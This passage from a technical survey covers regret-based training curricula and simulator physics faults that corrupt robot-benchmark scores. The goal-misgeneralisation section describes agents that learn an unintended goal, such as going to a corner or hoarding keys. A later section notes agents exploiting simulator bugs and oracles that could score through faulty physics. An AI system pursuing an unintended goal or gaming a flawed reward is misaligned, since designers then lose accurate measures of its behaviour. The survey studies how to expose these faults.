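Driving researchers have the same problem. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), searches that maximise collisions can produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot. A car that trains on these gets the same large penalty whatever it does, so it learns little about avoiding accidents and may become too cautious.

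Regret is positive only on levels where the agent could do better, so choosing levels with positive regret excludes those that are impossible and those where the agent already does as well as possible. In a maze with no path to the goal, for example, even the best policy scores zero, so the regret is zero.

### How PAIRED works

Nobody knows the best policy for a newly generated level, so Dennis and colleagues used a second agent as a stand-in. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a generator, the tested agent and a reference agent together:

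1. The generator builds a level. In the mazes, it places the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The tested agent and the reference agent each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the reference agent's best score minus the tested agent's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The generator and the reference agent receive the regret as their reward, and the tested agent receives its negative.
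5. The cycle repeats with a new level.

If faster solutions earn more, the generator gets the highest reward for the easiest level that the reference agent solves and the tested agent fails. The levels therefore get harder gradually as the tested agent improves. On two difficult hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained on the lowest-scoring levels succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels solved neither maze.

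Dennis and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in which the generator and reference agent can't jointly raise the regret, the tested agent has a minimax-regret policy, one whose worst-case regret is as small as possible. Training may never reach such an equilibrium.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a further guarantee, that at equilibrium the agent can solve every solvable level. But the original proof assumes that a single policy can succeed on all those levels, which is false when two levels look the same but need different actions.

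### When the search favours what the agent cannot know

PAIRED's reference agent gets the same kind of observations as the tested agent, but it can still gain a hidden advantage because it trains alongside a generator that gets more reward when the reference agent succeeds. If the generator keeps putting the goal behind the left-hand door, the reference agent can learn to go left without seeing the goal.

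Scoring the reference agent by its best attempt gives it a second advantage. Suppose two identical agents guess between two doors, and each makes five attempts. The reference agent's best attempt succeeds 97% of the time, while the tested agent averages 50%. The estimated regret is 0.47, although neither agent is better.

The corridor example shows where exact regret leads. With the short corridor worth 10 when dry and −20 when wet, and the long one worth 4, the robot's regret is:

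| Robot's choice | Floor is dry | Floor is wet |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0 | 24 |
| Long corridor | 6 | 0 |

Suppose the generator chooses the probability *p* that the floor is wet, and the robot can't inspect the floor. The robot's lowest achievable average regret is then the information gap, which peaks at 4.8 when *p* = 0.2, so the generator chooses that value. The robot's minimax-regret policy takes the short corridor one time in five, which gives an average regret of 4.8 whether the floor is dry or wet.

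Training cannot remove those 4.8 points. If the generator could also build a cluttered room where the robot loses 3 points through poor planning, it would still choose the wet floor, and the robot would never practise in the room.

The search also distorts the frequency of hidden facts. If only 1% of floors are wet in the real building, always taking the short corridor averages 9.7, but the minimax-regret policy averages 5.14. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of shift and proves that its method avoids it. The method keeps the true frequencies for facts the agent can't determine and lets the search vary the rest. The designer has to know those frequencies to use the method.

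As with the storeroom heater, hidden facts cause unavoidable regret only when they call for different actions. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) states this condition formally. Some losses also shrink with experience. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) compares a controller that must stay safe with an oracle that knows a hidden parameter fixed across many episodes. If the controller can safely gather information in each episode, the upper bound on its loss per episode falls as it becomes less uncertain about the parameter. A delivery robot could learn in this way how often a building's floors are wet, but not whether a floor is wet today.

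### Irreducible regret and a remedy

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use the term "irreducible regret" for the loss that no policy can avoid. Their example mixes ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones, in which the agent has to turn left or right without knowing where the goal is. A correct turn gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so guessing averages 0 and the regret is 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the regret there cannot exceed 0.9. A search that perfectly maximizes regret therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, and the agent stops learning to solve ordinary ones.

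Their remedy, ReMiDi, runs the search in rounds. After the first round, it freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels found so far. It then searches only among levels the agent can tell apart from those, and repeats. Beukman and colleagues prove that each new round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't raise the worst-case regret on the rest.

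One experiment compared ReMiDi with a search that used exact regret, in a game where the agent pulls one of 64 levers and the generator decides whether to show which lever is correct. Rewards are ten times larger when the answer is hidden, so guessing at random then has a regret of about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. The regret search trained its agent almost entirely on hidden answers. Both agents learned minimax-regret policies and solved about 1 in 64 hidden cases, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, the ReMiDi agent was always right, while the other agent was effectively guessing.

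In another experiment, four simulated robots had to learn to walk despite disturbances to their movements. The generator could instead choose levels where the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows walking scores without disturbances, as the mean and standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Levels chosen by | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
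|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −49 ± 4 | −16 ± 3 | 86 ± 15 | 148 ± 67 |
| Highest regret | −50 ± 2 | −19 ± 14 | 67 ± 19 | 126 ± 68 |
| ReMiDi | 257 ± 35 | 321 ± 16 | 193 ± 2 | 344 ± 21 |

The regret search did no better here than a plain search for failures, because both chose mostly guessing levels.

Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to have high irreducible regret, and they note that irreducible regret hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They suggest that this is partly because earlier methods estimated regret badly, so the problem may grow as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a history could have come from an earlier level, which is easy in a small game but not in a realistic simulator. ReMiDi doesn't correct the frequencies of hidden facts either. In the corridor, it would freeze the robot's one-in-five policy and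 move on to the cluttered room.

### Regret as a defence against the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to address goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. For example, if the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, a mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

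Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, and scores run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. But its regret in those rare mazes can be close to 1, so a search for high-regret mazes would find them. The study proves that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels.

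This proof assumes the agent can see which level it is in. If it can't, the guarantee weakens by the difference in irreducible regret between the worst mix of levels and the mix in deployment. In the corridor with 1% wet floors, this difference is 4.8 − 0.24 = 4.56, which is exactly what the minimax-regret robot loses.

The experiments used three grid worlds. The share of levels that reveal the wrong goal ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The baseline method trained on random levels. PLR⊥ instead kept a store of the random levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on those. ACCEL also made small edits to the stored levels. PLR⊥ and ACCEL each ran with two estimates of the best possible score: the highest score the agent had achieved on that level, and the exact maximum, calculated by an oracle.

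In two of the worlds, random training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels revealed the difference between that goal and the intended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret methods generally needed a much smaller share. ACCEL with the oracle learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only 1 level in 100,000 revealed the difference.

Without the oracle, the results depended on how well the method estimated regret. In the third environment, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the wrong goal is to hoard keys. The levels that reveal this goal have many keys and few chests, so the agent seldom gets a high score there by chance. The highest score so far was therefore well below the true maximum, and the method underestimated regret on these levels. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random training.

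The oracle avoided the error by checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and chests on a 13 × 13 grid. It is a true upper bound, unlike most oracles in driving and household benchmarks, but nobody can do the same calculation for a robot in a kitchen.

These results are good evidence that regret can expose a wrong goal under favourable conditions. The agent could see the whole grid, so no irreducible regret interfered with the search. The reward was also correct in the rare levels, which designers can't take for granted. When the training mix contained no revealing levels, only a version of ACCEL whose edits could create them succeeded. The regret methods needed about twice the computing time for the same number of training steps, but this doesn't explain their advantage. In one world, when revealing levels made up the smallest shares of the mix, random training for 1.5 billion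 steps still did worse than most regret methods did after 200 million.

#### Estimating regret with hints

A privileged hint can replace the reference agent. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write games and tool-use tasks, then train on them. To estimate the gap on each task, they took the model's average score over 16 attempts with a hint and subtracted its average over 16 attempts without one. The hint raised the average score from 0 to 1.00 on one task and from 0.30 to 0.65 on another. They wanted to make models more capable, not safer, but the estimate would work for either purpose.

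A hint may contain an insight that the model could have worked out or a fact that it had no way to find. Both raise the score equally, but training can supply only the insight. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by forbidding hints that give the exact answer. They also reward tasks that the model wins 40–60% of the time without a hint. This excludes tasks the model cannot win, but a coin toss would still pass because its win rate is 50%.

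### Keeping only what an oracle can solve

Many evaluators use the simpler safeguard of keeping only scenarios that an oracle can solve, as SCOPER does with its privileged teacher. *GroundAct* (2025) ran oracle agents with complete knowledge of the environment on 1,518 household scenarios that people had already checked, and kept the 1,500 that the oracles solved. Mei and colleagues define a driving scenario as solvable if at least one policy can get through it safely, and use a rule-based expert to guide their generator towards such scenarios. Combined with matching scenarios to the car's current ability, this guidance cut training steps by up to 40.6%.

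The filter does remove impossible cases. In a navigation task, *No Regrets* (2024) tested a search that ranked levels by the agent's failure rate. The search worked well when the researchers sampled only solvable levels, but otherwise it favoured unsolvable ones and performed badly. A written solution is weaker protection than a successful run. In *ARE* (2025), annotators supplied a solution for every scenario and a second annotator solved it independently, yet the researchers found some broken scenarios only because every model failed them.

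The oracle can also solve scenarios that depend on facts the agent can't discover, such as whether a hidden heater in a storeroom is on. Searching for failures concentrates these scenarios. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 scenarios. In 20 of them success is impossible, in 30 the agent has to guess a hidden fact and fails half the time, and the other 950 are fair, with the agent failing each at most 30% of the time. The 50 scenarios with the highest failure rates are then the 20 impossible ones and the 30 that require a guess. The oracle filter removes only the impossible ones, so a developer who studies the worst 30 of the remaining scenarios will see only those that require a guess, even though they made up just 3% of the original set.

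### A reference with the same observations

A better filter uses a reference agent with the same observations, actions and time limit as the tested agent. The evaluator redraws the hidden facts for each attempt, at frequencies fixed in advance, so the reference agent can't memorise them. A scenario passes if the reference agent's average score over all the versions that look alike is high enough. Using its best score instead would again let scenarios pass because of lucky guesses.

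The search can then rank scenarios by *J*(ρ) − *J*(π), where ρ is the reference and π the tested agent. The reference can't score above the observation-limited optimum, so this difference is never larger than the method gap, and the tested agent could have closed all of it with the information it had. In the T-mazes both agents can only guess, so the difference is zero and the search moves on to the ordinary mazes.

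But this filter also discards fair scenarios that are too hard for the reference, including any where both agents have the same weakness. Using several references or testing people helps. Another option is a privileged expert that ignores whatever the agent's sensors can't show, like the one Nguyen and colleagues built for driving, though it still knows the exact position of everything in view. Evaluators should keep a separate list of scenarios that the oracle solves and the reference doesn't. Some will be merely difficult. The others show where the robot needs another sensor, which is useful to a safety team even though these scenarios can't help compare planners.

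*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related rule, accepting a scenario only if the tested car has a legitimate response once the other car's dangerous move is observable. The tested car must keep to its original path and speed until shortly after that move begins. In one example, the tested car brakes at 2.8 m/s² after another car cuts in. The method's rate of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher than that of a conventional search tuned for each type of scenario. The response may still be slightly too good, because the program calculates it after fixing the other car's whole path.

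This rule can also reject scenarios in which a careful driver would avoid a collision. Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time of one second, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead. At 14 m/s the car needs 28 m to stop and hits the pedestrian, but at 10 m/s it needs about 17 m and stops in time. Zeng and colleagues' rule would exclude the scenario if the car's original speed was 14 m/s. A reference that slows down whenever a van blocks its view would avoid the collision, so an evaluator using it would keep a useful test of caution. If the pedestrian steps out only 5 m ahead, the car has to be travelling below 4 m/s to stop in time, and whether the scenario is kept depends on how heavily the score penalises slow driving.

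## When the simulator's ground truth is wrong

In a simulated test, one physics engine moves the objects, supplies the positions that the oracle reads, and produces the state that a script checks for success or damage. A fault in the engine can therefore corrupt the oracle, the score and the safety label together. Comparing the three may not reveal the fault, because they can all be wrong in the same way.

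### A can thrown out of a basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator fault in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. In one run, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. In a single 4-millisecond simulation step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot was not touching it. The can flew out, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

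The contact solver is the part of a physics engine that pushes overlapping objects apart. RoboTwin's engine, PhysX, sometimes reported an overlap between the can and the basket wall when the two pieces were a median of 15 mm apart. The cause was a fixed threshold in the code that measures distances. PhysX ignores a triangle with corners *a*, *b* and *c* as too thin to use if

|*ab* × *ac*|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷,

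with lengths in metres. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm gives 0.018⁴ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, so PhysX ignores it even though it is a perfectly good triangle. The distance calculation then stops early and can return a false overlap. The median false overlap was 21.5 mm, and removing that in one step takes a speed of 0.0215/0.004 ≈ 5.4 m/s.

SimuGuard, Zhou and colleagues' auditing tool, looks for contacts that send an object moving faster than the robot or gravity can explain. The object must have touched something in the last 40 ms, be moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and have changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. It must then travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep hitting its container violently. SimuGuard discards the event if a fall would explain the speed, or if the robot was pushing something that carried the object along. It can also replay a run exactly, or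 with one physics setting changed.

The fault also affects RoboTwin's oracle, a script that knows the true position of every object. RoboTwin tests a policy from a starting state only if the script succeeds there first. On the can task, the script had failed from 22 starting states, and 16 of those failures involved an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues limited how fast PhysX separates overlapping objects, the script succeeded from 13 of those 16 states. The check was meant to remove impossible tasks, but the fault had made it remove some that were possible. SCOPER's privileged teacher is used similarly, so a fault in its simulator could have the same effect.

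The fix replaced the threshold with 2⁻⁴⁶, the much smaller value from a later version of PhysX. In new runs on five tasks with thin-walled containers, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, up from 89, and no ejections occurred. Its success rate on 39 other tasks hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues also replayed the recorded actions of 260 earlier runs in the repaired engine. Of the 40 failures that SimuGuard had flagged, 34 became successes. Three of the four failures it hadn't flagged also became successes, so it missed at most three artefacts that had turned a success into a failure. But 36 successes became failures, 27 of them in unflagged runs, because the repair also changes ordinary gripping slightly and recorded actions can't adjust. The number of successes went from 216 to 217, so an evaluator who looked only at that total would have concluded that the fault didn't matter. Replays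 are useful for checking the detector, but measuring the effect on the score requires new runs in which the policy can react.

### What a 15.9% flag rate means

On RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, SimuGuard flagged 15.9% of 4,800 runs by two policies. One of the researchers then watched 100 flagged and 100 unflagged runs. From these labels, they estimated a precision of 26% (the share of flagged runs with a real artefact) and a recall of 84% (the share of runs with a real artefact that SimuGuard flagged). The true rate is therefore about

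0.159 × 0.26 / 0.84 ≈ 4.9%,

or one run in 20, not one in six.

SimuGuard's precision is low mainly because real artefacts are rare and harmless events, such as a shelf rack sliding on a table, can look similar. Flagging runs at random would give a precision of about 5%, so SimuGuard does considerably better than chance. On RoboTwin's can task, where ejections are common, five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible.

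The recall is much less certain because it depends on a single miss among the 100 unflagged runs. The 95% interval for that miss rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the upper end, the true rate of artefacts would be nearly 9%, and SimuGuard would have found fewer than half of them. The miss was also a different kind of fault, a remote control that stuck to an open gripper.

Treating every flag as an artefact would exaggerate the effect on scores. Dropping all flagged runs raises the success rate of one policy, π0.5, from 28.1% to 29.9%, but the human review supports an increase only to 28.5%. Most of the larger increase comes from discarding ordinary runs that happened to fail more often.

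### Success checks and invalid tests

A success check can be wrong even when the physics is right, because it tests only what its designers wrote down. RoboTwin's checks use the gripper opening that the policy commanded, so a jammed gripper could presumably count as open. They also don't test how an object reached its final position. On the can task, 16 of LingBot-VA's successes included an ejection, and some of these may have counted as successes because the can fell back into the basket.

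In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed a robot's instruction from "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container", but the success check still tested for the container on the plate. The robot first released the container in the wrong place, which counted as a safety violation, and later passed the check.

EAST injects faults like this one into RoboTwin tasks, along with hidden objects, altered friction and delayed commands. It assigns each run one of six outcomes, so that a broken test doesn't count as safe or unsafe behaviour.

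| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | the software or hardware running the test failed |
| Invalid test | the records don't confirm that the fault took effect, or are incomplete |
| No trigger | the fault took effect, but the policy never met the hazard |
| Ordinary failure | the task failed without a safety violation |
| Defended | the policy met the hazard and handled it safely |
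| Safety failure | the policy met the hazard and broke a safety rule |

In the main comparison, 600 attempts produced 515 valid tests, of which 182 were safety failures, a rate of 35.3%. Counting the other 85 attempts as passes would have lowered the rate to 30.3%. In 82 of the valid tests, the robot completed the task despite a safety violation.

These categories identify tests with missing evidence, but not tests with incorrect physics. If the engine simulates a collision that shouldn't have happened and records it fully, the test still counts as valid. Tian and colleagues found no safety failures in 600 runs without an injected fault, but their definition of a safety failure requires the policy to have encountered an injected hazard, so this result isn't evidence that the physics was correct. In another experiment, all 1,600 exact replays reproduced the original behaviour, but replays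 can reproduce an engine fault just as reliably.

EAST used the same release of the simulation software in which Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts. The effect on EAST's results was probably small, since LingBot-VA had artefacts in only 5 of 240 runs on the six tasks that EAST uses. But EAST tested other policies and altered the physics, so it would be worthwhile to run SimuGuard on its safety failures.

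### From newtons to violations

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety labels to runs of two existing benchmarks, LIBERO and a set of kitchen tasks called RoboCasa-365. It records forces, positions and joint torques during each run and compares them with fixed limits.

| Signal | Limit |
|---|---|
| Contact force | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that isn't part of the task | 5 mm |
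| Tilt of a carried object | 15° |
| Downward slip of a held object | 2 cm |
| Torque at a joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | none allowed |

A limit applies only where it makes sense for the task. For example, putting a bottle in a wine rack requires tilting it, so the tilt limit doesn't apply. A run is unsafe if any applicable signal exceeds its limit. A separate severity score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at a more extreme value (400 N for force). A force of 201 N scores 0.005 and one of 500 N scores 1, although each counts as one violation.

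By these rules, even the 15 policies that succeeded on more than 90% of LIBERO tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. On RoboCasa-365, 38–56% of each policy's successes were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues call the limits "simulator-side proxies" rather than certified safety thresholds. The 200 N force limit comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, but these scenes contain no people. An egg would break well below that force, while a worktop could take more. Halving the force limit raises the average share of unsafe successes on RoboCasa-365 from 46% to 71%, and raising the limit to 500 N lowers the share to about 26%. At 500 N, none of the five task sets kept the same single safest policy.

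The measured forces are also uncertain. MuJoCo, which runs both benchmarks, calculates contact once per step, so the size of a brief impact partly depends on the engine. Half of the runs that broke the force limit on LIBERO never exceeded it for more than one control step (50 ms) at a time. Counting a violation only when the force exceeds the limit for two steps in a row removes 64% of LIBERO's force violations, but this would discard real impacts along with any false ones.

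In one LIBERO run, Zhou and colleagues found that MuJoCo reported a mug 243 mm deep in a microwave's plate, with a force of 412 N, while its own distance calculation gave 1.4 mm. That force is suspect, but SafeVLA-Bench would give it the maximum severity. SimuGuard found only two artefacts in 400 LIBERO runs, far too few to explain a force-violation rate of about 12%. However, it would miss a false force that didn't throw anything.

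#### A health score for each object

DamageSim, which Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, in *OOPSIEVERSE*, built for two simulators, measures harm more finely. Each part of an object starts with a health of 100 and loses health through force, heat, cold or liquid. For force, DamageSim separates the contact forces that act along the part's acceleration, as in an impact, from those at right angles to it, as in a squeeze. With totals *F*∥ and *F*⊥, the damage in one step is

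Λ × max(α*F*∥ + β*F*⊥ − *E*, 0),

where *E* is the load the part can bear, Λ sets how fast damage builds up beyond it, and α and β weight the two kinds of force. An egg can have a low *E* and a high Λ, and a saucepan the reverse. An object's health is that of its most damaged part.

In most of the paper's experiments, a completed task counts as safe if every object's health stays above 95. NVIDIA's GR00T model opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so safely in only 4% under a stricter rule that allowed no damage.

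DamageSim avoids using a single force limit for every object, but it still relies on the engine's contact forces, so a false contact would lower an object's health too. People also have to set the parameters for each object, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the formulas only approximate real damage. The force formula also leaves out the length of the time step, so halving the time step would double the damage from a steady squeeze unless the user adjusted Λ.

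### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

An error cancels out of the gap between a policy and an oracle only if it changes both scores by the same number of points. Most engine faults don't. Suppose an ejection ruins a tenth of all would-be successes, whichever controller is used. An oracle that should score 90% scores 81%, and a policy that should score 60% scores 54%. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 27. The oracle loses more points because it would otherwise get the can into the basket more often.

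How often a controller encounters a fault also depends on how it moves, so two equally good controllers can lose different numbers of points. Before the repair, the policy HyVLA scored 90 out of 100 on the five container tasks and LingBot-VA scored 89. After the repair, HyVLA scored 94 and LingBot-VA scored 98.

The error is largest when an oracle exploits the fault. Suppose a task is impossible in reality, but the simulator's faulty physics ejects the object into the right place in 2% of attempts. An oracle that can reset the simulation and try 100 times will succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%, while a policy with one attempt will succeed 2% of the time. The 85-point gap would look like the value of privileged access, and a search for environments with a large gap to the oracle would favour these tasks.

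Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents exploited simulator bugs during training, but they don't report an oracle doing so. They also found that some objects in RoboLab stuck to an open gripper, which could let an oracle carry something it hadn't grasped.

A safety filter trained on the true simulator state could learn which positions trigger false contacts and avoid them. Part of its advantage over a camera-based filter would then come from knowledge of a simulator bug, and a real robot doesn't need that knowledge.

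Evaluators can look for these problems by auditing the oracle's successes as well as the tested system's failures, and by running the oracle and the system in a second engine. Zhou and colleagues started a can at 300 positions in its basket, almost all of which made the can and basket overlap. The can flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo, so a solution that relied on this ejection in PhysX would probably fail in MuJoCo. A second engine won't reveal errors that both engines share, such as an unrealistic friction value copied from the same file.

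### Whether simulated rankings hold on real robots

Zhou and colleagues compared five models on the five container tasks in simulation and on three similar tasks with a real two-armed robot.

| Model | Successes in 30 real runs | Successes in 100 runs, original engine | Successes in 100 runs, repaired engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 24 | 89 | 98 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 23 | 86 | 98 |
| LingBot-VLA | 21 | 82 | 95 |
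| HyVLA | 20 | 90 | 94 |
| StarVLA | 10 | 60 | 71 |

After the repair, the rank correlation between the simulator and the real robot rose from 0.40 to 0.97, where 1 means the same order. This is encouraging but fragile, because only four successes separate the top four models on the real robot. HyVLA succeeded in 196 of 200 further runs in the repaired engine, for a total of 290 out of 300. Using that total puts it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lowers the correlation to about 0.87. The models on the real robot had also been trained on 100 extra real demonstrations of each task, so they weren't quite the same as the models in the simulator.

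A second comparison covered eight models on seven tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with both simulated and real versions. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.81, but some models' success rates differed widely. X-VLA succeeded in 15.8% of simulated runs but only 3.3% of real ones, while InternVLA-A1 went from 2.1% to 7.2%. Correcting for contact artefacts didn't change the order of any pair, so these artefacts don't explain the remaining disagreement.

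There is less evidence about safety scores. Fan and colleagues used video to check a small real arm for two kinds of violation, and found that 4 of its 26 successes were unsafe. This confirms that unsafe successes happen on hardware, but the plausible range for the unsafe share of successes is about 6% to 34%, which is too wide to test the simulated rates.

Balaji and colleagues tested whether reducing simulated damage also reduces real damage. They trained one policy on demonstrations collected without damage feedback, and another on a larger set from which they had removed the damaging runs. On a real arm, the first policy behaved unsafely in 75% of 20 trials, for example by spilling water on a laptop, and the second in 15%. Both policies completed about the same share of tasks. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so DamageSim's signal seems to track real harm in these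 two tasks.

Neither these hardware tests nor the real-robot runs of the CORE filter included a privileged oracle. They support some simulated rankings of deployable policies, but they don't show whether the gap between a policy and its oracle would be the same size on a real robot. An evaluator could test that in a laboratory by using motion-capture cameras to give the oracle nearly exact object positions.
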